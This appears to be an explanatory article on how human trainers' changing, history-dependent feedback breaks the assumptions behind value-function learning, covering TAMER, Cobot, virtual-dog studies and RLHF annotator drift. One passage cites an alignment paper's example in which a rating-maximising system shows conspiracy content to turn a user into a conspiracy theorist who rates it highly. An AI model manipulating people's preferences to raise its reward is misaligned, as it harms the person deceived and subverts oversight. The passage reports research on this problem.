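# Non-stationary and non-Markovian human reward in value-function learning

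## What value functions assume about reward, and how a human trainer breaks it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from a stream of numbers called rewards. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards. For example, a tidying robot might get a point for each can it picks up and nothing otherwise. In a smaller line of work, a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the software converts the presses into rewards. People have trained agents this way to play Tetris, cook in a simulated kitchen and behave sociably in a text-based online world. The trainer must be able to judge whether the task is going well, but doesn't need to be able to program or do the task.

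*Human reward* is a numerical signal that comes from a trainer's positive or negative feedback. Many learning algorithms use reward to estimate values, meaning how much reward will follow from a given situation. The standard theory of these estimates applies to a fixed reward rule, but a person's rule may change as their standards rise or their patience runs out. A trainer may also respond less warmly to a good move when it comes right after a blunder.

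### States, returns and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects future states and rewards. A photograph of a flying ball is not a Markov state because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

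A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. The return is all the reward from now on, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step it lies further off:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is *myopic*. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. The advantage is their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe it as the gain from an action relative to the average action taken in that state.

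In an invented example, a robot has to learn to press a button on a wall, and it is either far from the wall or near it. When it is far away, the trainer gives it a reward of 1 for approaching and 0 for waiting where it is. Once near, it presses the button, receives 2, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always approaches and then presses, V(near) = 2 and V(far) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Waiting one step before approaching gives Q(far, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, so waiting has an advantage of 2.52 − 2.8 = −0.28.

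The sum for V(far) took a shortcut. It added one reward to the discounted value of the next state, and never listed the later rewards at all. The Bellman equation is that shortcut in general form:

V(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where the average E runs over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. An agent that doesn't know the reward function can still use the equation, by nudging V(s) towards the right-hand side every time it moves:

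V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

This is the temporal-difference (TD) update, where r is the reward just received and α is a step size. Sutton, in an early paper on TD methods, traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation. If the robot starts with both values at 0 and α = 0.5, its first run brings V(far) to 0.5 and V(near) to 1. The second run brings V(far) to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = 1.2. Part of that rise comes from the reward for pressing the button, which now affects V(far) through V(near). After enough runs, V(far) settles at 2.8 and V(near) at 2.

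### Where the reward rule enters

By definition, the return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ for any trainer. A human trainer can break the next step, which replaces the later return Gₜ₊₁ with V(s′), a number the agent looks up from the next state alone.

For that to be right, V has to be the same function at time t + 1 as at time t, and so the reward rule has to be *stationary*. If the trainer keeps changing the rule, there is a whole sequence of value functions, and the equation becomes

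Vₜ(s) = E[ Rₜ(s, a) + γVₜ₊₁(s′) ]

with a future rule on the right-hand side that nobody knows yet. Suppose the robot's trainer decides that merely approaching the wall no longer deserves praise. From that moment V(far) ought to be 1.8, though nothing about the robot or the room has changed. (1.8 is the *fixed-reward value*: what the state would be worth if today's rule never changed again.) The stored 2.8 meanwhile goes on feeding into the value of every state that leads to far. The aim of learning blurs too. As Zhang and colleagues put it, algorithms can look for the policy with the highest expected return because a stationary reward function makes that quantity well defined.

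The same replacement also requires *Markov reward*, meaning that what the agent can expect from s′ onwards must not depend on how it got there. Suppose the trainer gives 2 for pressing the button after a prompt approach but only 1 after a slow one. If half the runs are slow, V(near) ends up around 1.5, which is too low after a prompt approach and too high after a slow one. More training does not help, because 1.5 is the correct average and the agent has a single entry for two situations. An error from a changing rule can fade once the trainer stops changing it, but this error remains even when the rule is fixed.

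The usual way to handle changing rewards is to use a constant step size α, which gradually reduces the weight of old rewards in the average. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes a simple method of this kind, V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)], as suitable for non-stationary environments. This helps when a trainer's standards change over time, but not when the reward depends on what the robot did earlier, such as whether it dawdled.

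There is some evidence that the assumption matters in practice. In 2011, Pilarski and colleagues fed a trainer's approval and disapproval (+0.5 and −0.5) directly into an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value function side by side. According to Zhang and colleagues, it learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not. A similar assumption appears in the theory of reward shaping, which adds an auxiliary signal to a task's own reward to speed up learning. By a classical result, the best policy is unchanged if the signal is the discounted difference of a "potential", a number attached to each state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this result assumes the potential does not vary with time, whereas the guidance in current systems, including feedback, changes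 during training. According to that review, it is unresolved how fast a signal can adapt before the learner becomes unstable.

### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a well-known method that doesn't use returns. TAMER fits a *reward model*, a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the human reward for an action, and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

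At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. If so, it adjusts the model by a fraction of the difference between the reward and the model's prediction for the action just taken. If not, it leaves the model unchanged, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. It then predicts the reward for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. When actions come too fast for a person to rate individually, the program spreads each reward over several recent steps. It weights each step by how likely a human reaction delay of that length is, and gives no weight to the last 0.2 seconds.

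The justification for ignoring the future is that the trainer has already thought about it. Someone who disapproves of a move usually does so because of where it leads, so Knox and Stone treat the feedback as a direct label on recent behaviour, and learning becomes ordinary curve-fitting. Nine people trained Tetris agents for them. After practice, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the nearest comparable learner in their table managed 5. (Methods that search over whole policies eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but they need hundreds of games before they learn anything.)

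Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later described TAMER as reinforcement learning with γ = 0, where the reward model is also the action-value function. They also noticed that every earlier project with human reward had discounted more steeply than usual. Projects with programmed rewards rarely use a γ below 0.9, while these used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One used 0.99, but its steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 percent of its weight.

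With γ = 0 there is no later return, so the replacement that causes the trouble in the Bellman equation never takes place. TAMER is still vulnerable because its model has only s and a as inputs. It needs only the right ordering of actions in each state, so a trainer who starts halving every reward doesn't change which action is best. But if the trainer rated one action during a generous first ten minutes and its rival during a stricter ten minutes later, the two ratings are on different scales. Knox and Stone expected the trainer's rule to change, so they favoured fitting methods that follow recent feedback.

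Myopia also forces the trainer to micromanage, because a reward model used only one step ahead can encode what to do in each state but not the goal of the task. This is the reason to return to value functions. In 2014 Knox and Stone did so with an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which puts the learned model into the Bellman equation in place of R. That again raised the question of how human reward affects value estimates.

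### Why human reward does not fit a fixed MDP

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) say in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that treating the trainer as part of the environment is technically incorrect for two separate reasons, whether human reward is added to the environment's reward or replaces it.

One is that human reward is not Markov. People react late, so a key press that arrives now may concern something the agent did half a second ago. Writing H′ for the reward, they express this as

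P(H′ | Sₜ, Aₜ) ≠ P(H′ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, Sₙ, Aₙ)

or in words: knowing the earlier states and actions changes what reward to expect, even when the current state and action are known. The formula is broader than the argument they give for it. Reaction delay matters in fast tasks, but in a game like Tetris with a couple of seconds between pieces the trainer can rate each placement before the next arrives, and where delay does bite, TAMER's spreading of credit goes some way to repair it. Other ways for the past to influence a rating, such as irritation over an earlier mistake, would satisfy the same formula and would not go away in a slow task.

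The other reason is that the trainer's reward function is a "moving target". In their example, a dog has to learn to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards the dog for going up to the wall. Once it does that reliably, the trainer rewards the approach less, and less emphatically, and saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, then for touching it higher up. The trainer is rewarding improvement rather than the absolute quality of the performance. An MDP has one reward function, so changing that function makes it a different MDP.

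Knox and colleagues offered these as conjectures to guide design and said they had not tested them experimentally. The only outside support they cite for the claim that human reward changes over time is that users of Cobot, a social agent in an online world, gave it less feedback as time went on, even though it was learning what they liked. If the reward function does change, then by definition no fixed MDP contains it, whatever trainers are like. Whether it changes, and by how much, are empirical questions they leave open.

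The dog story also mixes the two reasons. The trainer tightens the standard because the dog has been going up to the wall reliably, so the change is a response to earlier states and actions rather than to the passage of time. Whether that makes it a moving target or a dependence on history depends on what one counts as part of the state.

### The trainer state

The confusion clears up if the trainer gets a variable of his own. Write the human reward as

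h = H(s, a, x)

where x is the *trainer state*: whatever in the trainer affects the next rating and is missing from the agent's state, such as expectations, memory, mood or fatigue. H itself never changes. Everything that looks like a change in the reward rule comes from x, and x evolves by a rule of its own. What drives x determines which assumption fails.

If x depends on clock time, reward is non-stationary. For example, a trainer who tires over an hour rewards the same action less at minute fifty than at minute five, whatever the agent did in between. If x depends on past events, reward is non-Markovian, as when an owner doesn't praise a dog for jumping because it has just knocked over a lamp. If x summarises the agent's recent behaviour, reward is *policy-dependent feedback*, and the same action in the same state is rated differently once the agent's overall behaviour changes. Zhang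 and colleagues contrast this with TAMER's interpretation of feedback as independent of the policy. They give the example of a trainer who greatly rewards a slightly better action when it is new and stops once the agent takes it consistently. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2017 among people training a virtual dog.

Strictly speaking, policy-dependent feedback is a kind of dependence on past events, since a trainer who watches the agent knows its policy only from what it has done. It deserves its own name because, if the agent's policy is frozen, a trainer state that tracks typical behaviour settles down, and the reward then looks roughly stationary and Markov. Freezing the policy does not stop a tiring trainer from getting more tired, or the trainer who minds about the lamp from minding each time one falls.

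The wall robot can show how easily one kind of change in reward is mistaken for another. Let x be a running average of how often the robot approaches when it is far away. After every decision, x moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the robot approached and a tenth of the way towards 0 if it waited. Let the trainer's reward for approaching be 1 − x. Early on, x is near 0 and an approach earns almost 1. Once the robot approaches every time, x is close to 1 and an approach earns almost nothing. The fixed-reward value of approaching and then pressing falls from 2.8 towards 1.8 over the session. A trainer who tired at the same pace would leave an identical log. The logs would differ only if the robot went back to waiting, because the first trainer's praise would then return and the tired trainer's would not. One person can also be tired, cross about the lamp and used to better behaviour all at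 once.

If the agent knows x, adding x to the state solves the problem in theory. In the *augmented state* (s, x), H(s, a, x) is an ordinary reward function, fixed and dependent only on the current state and action. If the next x also depends only on the current s, a and x, the process is an MDP again and the Bellman equation holds. The running average meets this condition, but a tally of approaches over the last ten decisions does not, because updating the tally requires knowing which old decision is about to drop out of the window. A clock meets the condition but is not much use to a learner within a single session, because the agent reaches minute forty only once and cannot average over repeated visits. This approach also requires someone to specify x, which Knox and colleagues thought an insurmountable problem.

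The published model closest to this notation is the Dynamic Reward MDP, from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Its θ stands for a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what the agent does. A single transition rule governs the state and θ together, so the next θ can depend on the agent's action. Including θ in the state makes reward a fixed function of the state again, but the paper warns that this does not settle which θ should be used to evaluate the agent. The same warning applies to x. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises the ratings as Bob gives them will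 always choose to convert him.

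## How trainers' feedback changes over a training session

The trainer state x can affect feedback in at least four ways. Suppose the wall robot's trainer gives less reward for an approach at minute fifty than at minute five. The trainer may still like the approach but press the key less often. Their standard may have risen, so they no longer reward a plain approach. They may use the scale differently, giving one press where they used to give three. Or they may now want to teach the robot something else, such as keeping away from the wall.

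All four changes lower the average reward for approaching, and a log of key presses may not show which one happened. But they affect a learner differently. A smaller scale, such as halving every reward, leaves the best action unchanged, and methods exist for stabilising such ratings. A trainer who only presses less often hasn't changed their opinion. If the trainer now wants to teach something else, the old ratings are wrong. A higher standard is an intermediate case, because the old ratings may still put the actions in the right order. Most of the evidence concerns frequency, probably because presses are easy to count.

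### Silence read as zero

When a trainer gives feedback less often, the value estimate can become badly wrong even if the agent's behavior and the ratings themselves don't change. In a hypothetical example, an agent behaves the same way throughout a long session. The trainer gives it +1 on 80 percent of steps early on and on only 20 percent later, and is silent on the rest. If the program records silence as a reward of 0, the average reward per step falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the estimate falls from 8 to 2. If the program instead treats silence as missing data, it averages only the ratings it received, which are all +1, and the estimate stays at 10.

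Which reading is right depends on why the trainer went quiet. If the trainer is satisfied and sees no need to keep saying so, the fall to 2 is spurious. If silence now means "not good enough", a program that ignores silence misses a real change. (A model of the trainer can try to infer which it is.)

Treating silence as zero reward also favours new behaviours. Suppose the robot tries a dance and the trainer praises it half the time. Approaching now averages 0.2 and dancing 0.5, so a myopic agent will dance. If the agent treats silence as missing data, both actions average +1 and it has no reason to prefer either. That isn't ideal if the trainer much prefers approaching, but the agent doesn't abandon a good habit just because the trainer has stopped praising it.

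### Cobot

Something similar happened to Cobot in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chat and act by typing commands. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let LambdaMOO users train it. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, remarking on how quiet the room was, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people sign up to a statement like being tired of Monica Lewinsky. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted for less. Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to the current one. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the users present.

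Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The average reward per action fell over the five months. Cobot still learned the clear preferences of two users, whom the paper calls M and S, although a falling average would normally mean that learning had failed. M gave feedback on 594 actions and liked roll calls, which Cobot's policy for M chose 99 percent of the time. S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred remarks about the room, which Cobot's policy for S chose 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an even spread over nine actions. When either user was around, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that user liked. Even so, both gave less feedback as time went on.

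Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users' tastes may drift, because people in LambdaMOO prize novelty and can grow annoyed by a feature that once delighted them. Or their tastes may stay the same, and they may stop commenting once Cobot does what they want. The second explanation fits M and S better. The researchers also totaled the feedback, counting punishments and rewards equally, and this total fell too. If M and S had mainly become annoyed, punishments should have replaced some of the rewards and kept the total up. However, bored users can also stop reacting, and the study had no second Cobot that failed to learn, which would have shown how much feedback fades anyway.

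The curves are hard to interpret. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer. If many of them tried the commands when the commands were new and then left, the average would fall without any individual changing. M and S stayed, but neither the first paper nor the longer *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) makes clear whether their curves count only the actions Cobot took while they were present. If the curves count every action, M's curve would show the same decline if M just logged in less often.

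The data contain one sign of boredom. A user called O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated an old one. Cobot's state happened to include features for both, so the software could learn this as an ordinary state-dependent preference. The longer account also shows that people use the scale differently. M's feedback comes to about 1.0 points per rated action and S's to about 1.5. The papers don't report whether either figure changed over the five months.

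### Agents that misbehave on purpose

If trainers give less feedback because they are satisfied, an agent should be able to regain their attention by making mistakes. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) with students who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Nineteen students trained an ordinary agent, and thirty trained a reactive agent, which played worse when feedback became less frequent. The software's measure of frequency depended mainly on very recent feedback, so after steady feedback, a single unrated piece lowered it from 1 to 0.2. The reactive agent then chose at random among five moves, ranging from the best to the worst by its own ranking, and lower frequencies made bad moves more likely.

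Any misbehaviour might attract a trainer's attention, even if it isn't a response to a lack of feedback. To control for this, another thirty students trained a matched agent, which set its level of misbehaviour from a different trainer's feedback history.

Across all students, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the conditions. The researchers then looked only at students whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, because a deliberate mistake stands out only if the agent usually plays well. That left 16 students with ordinary agents, 10 with reactive ones and 10 with matched ones. In this smaller group, reactive agents received more feedback than ordinary ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

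Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, which is more than these numbers can bear. The selection may have produced the difference by itself, since someone who trains a good agent in spite of its deliberate mistakes is probably an unusually diligent trainer. The successful trainers also gave more feedback than the full sample in every condition, which is awkward for the idea that a good agent makes its trainer go quiet. (Of course, the extra feedback may be what made those agents good.)

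Both kinds of misbehaving agent also learned to play worse than the ordinary ones (p = 0.015 for the reactive agents and 0.024 for the matched), even though the researchers tested them with the deliberate mistakes switched off. The extra ratings may have been for mediocre moves, which doesn't help an agent choose among the best ones, or the trainers may have become frustrated and rated badly. Knox and colleagues suggest relabelling all the recorded moves with one fixed rule. If the misbehaving agents still learned worse from the new labels, the quality of the trainers' ratings would not explain the difference.

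Another experiment in the same paper also tested whether trainers give less feedback once they are satisfied with the agent. Twenty-seven students knew they were teaching an agent, while thirty believed they were critiquing a recording. The researchers' leading hypothesis was that the teachers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent played reasonably well, whereas the critics would have no such reason to stop. But the groups did not differ in how often they gave feedback over 720 pieces, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

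That result is weaker evidence against satisfaction than it seems. The instructions told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, so even satisfied trainers had little reason to give less feedback. For the misbehaviour experiment, the researchers asked students to press only if they felt it was necessary, and the students with ordinary agents gave less feedback than the teachers had. The wording of one sentence may therefore matter as much as anything the agent does. The paper plots feedback frequency over time for both experiments, but its tests only compare the conditions and don't show whether frequency fell during the session.

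### What the trainer is looking at

In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues varied what trainers saw but kept the agent's learning method the same (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*). They recruited 70 volunteers to train Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days, and analysed data from 51. Of these, 16 saw only the game, 16 saw the game with a bar graph of the lines cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw it with a graph of the agent's uncertainty. The uncertainty depended on how different the current board was from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, so any feedback, positive or negative, would lower it.

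| Compared with the plain game | Past performance shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more | 128% more |
| Pieces placed | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines per game at the end (plain game: 926.5) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The increases in key presses were statistically significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.016, one-sided tests). The abstract says that performance increased when trainers saw it, but the differences in lines cleared were not significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). The number of key presses depends on both how often trainers gave feedback and how strong it was, because pressing twice makes a rating stronger. But the number of pieces that received any feedback also rose with both graphs.

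These are totals, and the pattern is different per piece. Dividing key presses by pieces placed, using the group averages, suggests that trainers who saw past performance pressed only about 40 percent as often per piece as those with the plain game, while trainers who saw uncertainty pressed about 30 percent more often. So the agents that ended up with the highest average score had received the sparsest feedback. TAMER skips steps that get no feedback. If it had counted them as zero, these agents' good moves would have looked less valuable than the same moves in the plain game.

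The graphs also changed which boards trainers gave feedback on. A fuller analysis by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, found that these boards were similar across the three groups for the first 300 pieces. After that, trainers who saw uncertainty gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, while those who saw past performance kept to boards with a fairly level stack. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

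Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys just to shorten the bar. To test this, they added random rewards and punishments to the logs from the plain game, on a quarter of the steps where the trainer had given no feedback, and trained new agents on the result. These agents were similar to those of the uncertainty group in both lines cleared and average uncertainty. After the first 400 pieces, random feedback on half of the silent steps matched the recorded uncertainty better, which may mean that trainers became more distracted once their agents stopped improving. The match doesn't prove that anyone pressed keys at random. If the explanation is right, though, the display changed what the trainers were trying to achieve. That is a worse problem for a learner than fading feedback, because a program can skip silent steps but has no obvious way to recognise a reward given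 only to shorten the bar.

### Telling the explanations apart

The graphs provide some evidence that feedback fades more from lost interest than from fatigue, although fatigue is the simplest explanation. Li and colleagues assigned people to the three displays at random, so the volunteers with the plain game presumably tired no more easily than the others. They could also rest for a day and come back, yet they stopped much sooner.

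Boredom and satisfaction are harder to separate. An agent that suddenly plays badly gives a satisfied trainer something to correct and a bored trainer something new to watch, so extra feedback after deliberate mistakes would fit both. Raised standards are harder still, because a trainer who now expects more may respond to a merely decent move with silence, exactly as a satisfied trainer would. (Policy-dependent feedback, like that of the dog's trainer, has this effect.)

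The experimenter could bring back an early version of the agent, give the trainer a rest, and require the trainer to rate a recording from the start of the session. Together, these three tests would distinguish the explanations better than any one alone. None of these studies ran all three, and the predictions below follow from what the explanations mean.

| Why feedback fades | The early agent returns | The trainer rests | The trainer must rate an early recording again |
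|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Little response | Feedback recovers | Same rating, perhaps given with less care |
| Boredom | Some response, as to any novelty | Feedback recovers for a while | Same rating, or lower if the behaviour itself has become tiresome |
| Satisfaction | Feedback recovers, mostly as punishment | No change | Same rating |
| Raised standards | More punishment than the first time | No change | Lower rating |

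The compulsory rating is the most useful of the three because it removes the choice to stay silent. Any remaining difference must come from the trainer's standard, their use of the scale, what they want taught, or inconsistency. Adding one clearly excellent and one clearly bad reference clip would help separate these causes. If the ratings of all the clips shrink towards zero, the trainer is probably using the scale differently. If only the middling clip's rating drops, the standard has probably risen. If the order of the clips changes, the trainer may want something else.

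It would also help to have a comparison group spend the same amount of time watching an agent that never improves. If the group's feedback faded at the same rate, neither satisfaction nor a standard that rises with the agent's progress could be the main cause.

### Raters of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators score a language model's answers or choose the better of two. The language model then trains against a reward model fitted to their judgements. Some annotators do this for hours, so drift would matter in RLHF too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, among the common errors in such data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

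Showing annotators the same item twice is already a way to check on them, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a test of whether they have a stable opinion. In the paper's two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but they aren't evidence of drift, because someone who rates the same answer 70, then 40, then 65 is inconsistent without moving in any direction. People often form an opinion only when asked for one, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so a lower rating at minute fifty may not reflect a lasting change in the trainer. An experimenter would need several repeats per person, spread over the session, to distinguish a trend from noise.

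Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions cause a steady shift in what annotators prefer, and that annotators who share the conditions may shift together. They write pₛ for the probability that a rater in state s prefers one answer to another. The reward model then learns the average of pₛ over the states the raters were in. More labels will average the effect away if those states vary independently around a stable judgement, but not otherwise. In an invented example, a fresh rater prefers the careful answer 70 percent of the time, a strained rater prefers it 50 percent of the time, and half the labels come from strained raters. The reward model will then settle on 60 percent however many labels it gets.

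The paper sets out a plan for testing this but has no measurements of raters yet. It also explains that existing RLHF datasets may not be enough. They often include timestamps, but they only sometimes identify individual raters and usually leave out how long a rater had been working, what they had just read and when they last took a break.

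## Feedback that depends on how well the agent already behaves

Trainers who have to rate every step can't gradually stop giving feedback, so a change in their ratings must have some other cause. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this kind of set-up in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* to test whether people judge an action by comparing it with the agent's usual behaviour. Tiredness can explain why feedback tapers off, but it is much less likely to explain why one trainer praises an action that another criticises.

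### The virtual dog

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them by a detour that began with a step left, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

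After every step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. The options included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. Training lasted three runs, all programmed in advance, so the ratings did not affect the dog's behavior. Each dog behaved as its label indicated in the first two runs, then took the detour in the third. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step of the third run, when all the dogs made the same move from the same square.

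| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the "bad" group differed from both of the others (p < 0.01 for each, corrected for multiple tests), but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ from each other.

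The dog's past clearly affected the ratings. Whether trainers of bad dogs rated the step positively on average is less certain, since a two-sided test of their ratings would give a p of about 0.09. Their median is far above their mean, which suggests that most of them praised the dog and a minority punished it quite hard. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. The label in the instructions always matched the dog's behaviour, so the design can't separate the effect of what trainers saw from the effect of what they had been told.

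A reward model that takes only the state and action as input must assign this step a single value. The average of the three group means is about −6, a mildly negative value that doesn't describe any of the groups.

### The advantage as a model of praise

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's rating is roughly the advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose, for illustration, that the route through the green is worth 0, the detour 1 and the short route 2. If the dog always takes the same route, the value of its current policy is the value of that route, and the rating of any route is that route's value minus the value of the dog's current one.

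| The dog always takes | Rating of the green route | Rating of the detour | Rating of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green route | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The detour | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The short route | −2 | −1 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues show that such ratings reproduce three strategies that resemble animal trainers' reward schedules. In *differential feedback*, a bigger improvement earns a bigger reward. For example, a dog that always walks through the green gets +1 for the detour and +2 for the short route. In *diminishing returns*, the reward for a good action shrinks as the agent adopts it. A dog that takes the short route half the time and the green route otherwise has an average value of 1, so the short route earns +1. The reward falls to 0.2 when the dog takes the short route nine times out of ten, and to 0 when it always does. In *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards a mediocre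 action while it is an improvement and punishes it later, so the reward for the detour goes from +1 to −1.

They also argue that learners should be able to benefit from these strategies. With diminishing returns, the trainer does less work and doesn't need to announce when training is over. Policy shaping always gives the agent some way to improve, even when its behaviour is far from the target.

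The model also requires trainers to know how the agent currently behaves, and people seem to be good at judging this. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 37 people trained a virtual dog over eight "game days" and judged its ability after each one. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. On average, a person's judgements correlated at 0.95 with the dog's true chance of acting optimally. Their judgements of how much it had improved since the previous day were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. An earlier report of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, gives 0.85 for improvement, so that figure depends heavily on the analysis. The advantage model needs only the judgement of current ability, since it compares an action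 with the agent's current behaviour.

### An absolute standard as well

The model at least matches the sign of the ratings for the bad and good dogs, but it fails for the alright dogs. They took the detour in all three runs, so the last detour was no better or worse than usual and its advantage was about zero. Yet the alright dogs' average rating for it was the lowest of the three groups.

The simplest explanation is that trainers also apply an absolute standard. They had asked for the fastest clean route, and a detour isn't the fastest. Trainers may also have punished the alright dog for ignoring two runs of feedback on the same mistake. Telling some trainers that the dog can't learn between runs would help separate these explanations. If they still punished an unchanged detour, disobedience could not be the reason.

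Ho and colleagues found the mirror image of this result with a dog that learned to behave perfectly. They had 41 people train it to reach a house by a path, without entering the garden. The dog improved for four days and then made no mistakes for seven. By then the correct steps had an advantage of zero, but on the following day trainers still gave them an average reward of about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where "Good dog!" was marked at 0.5. The rewards did fall by about 0.05 a day during training. At that rate, they would have reached zero after roughly nine more days, so the experiment doesn't show whether the praise was permanent or only slow to fade.

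A formula with both parts gets most of the signs right. Let c be +1 for the correct action and −1 for any other, and let

rating = w × advantage + (1 − w) × c

where w is the weight of the comparison with current behaviour. Take w = 0.6 and the invented route values from above. The detour then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 from the trainer of a bad dog, −0.4 from the trainer of an alright dog and −1 from the trainer of a good dog, while a perfect dog still gets +0.4 for the correct action. On the same scale, the measured averages are +0.20, −0.37 and −0.22 for the detour, and 0.43 for the perfect dog. The close matches are partly luck, since nothing fixes the route values or the weight in advance and the two experiments used different grids. The prediction for the good dog is far too harsh. Perhaps its trainers took one detour for a slip and forgave it.

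The absolute part is central to how Ho and colleagues interpret reward. They contrast two views of what a trainer is doing when giving a dog a biscuit. In the first, the biscuit is an incentive, and the dog is supposed to want as many as possible. In the second, it is a message that the last action was correct, and the dog is supposed to work out what the trainer wants. They conclude that people mostly use rewards as messages. But the simplest message, "correct" or "incorrect", doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the 2015 report concedes that it doesn't fully explain why rewards diminish. The report suggests that trainers may also consider what the learner has already learned.

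People who receive feedback seem to make the same allowance. Ho and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which learners took praise as a good sign if the teacher didn't know their ability, and as a bad sign if the teacher did. Someone who praises you for an easy success presumably didn't expect much. Similarly, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people treat punishment as a signal to interpret rather than a quantity to minimise. Ho is an author of this paper, the 2019 paper and the virtual-dog experiment, so the three are not fully independent checks.

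Some trainers fit neither description. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to rate single steps by 24 dogs. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

### What a value learner makes of it

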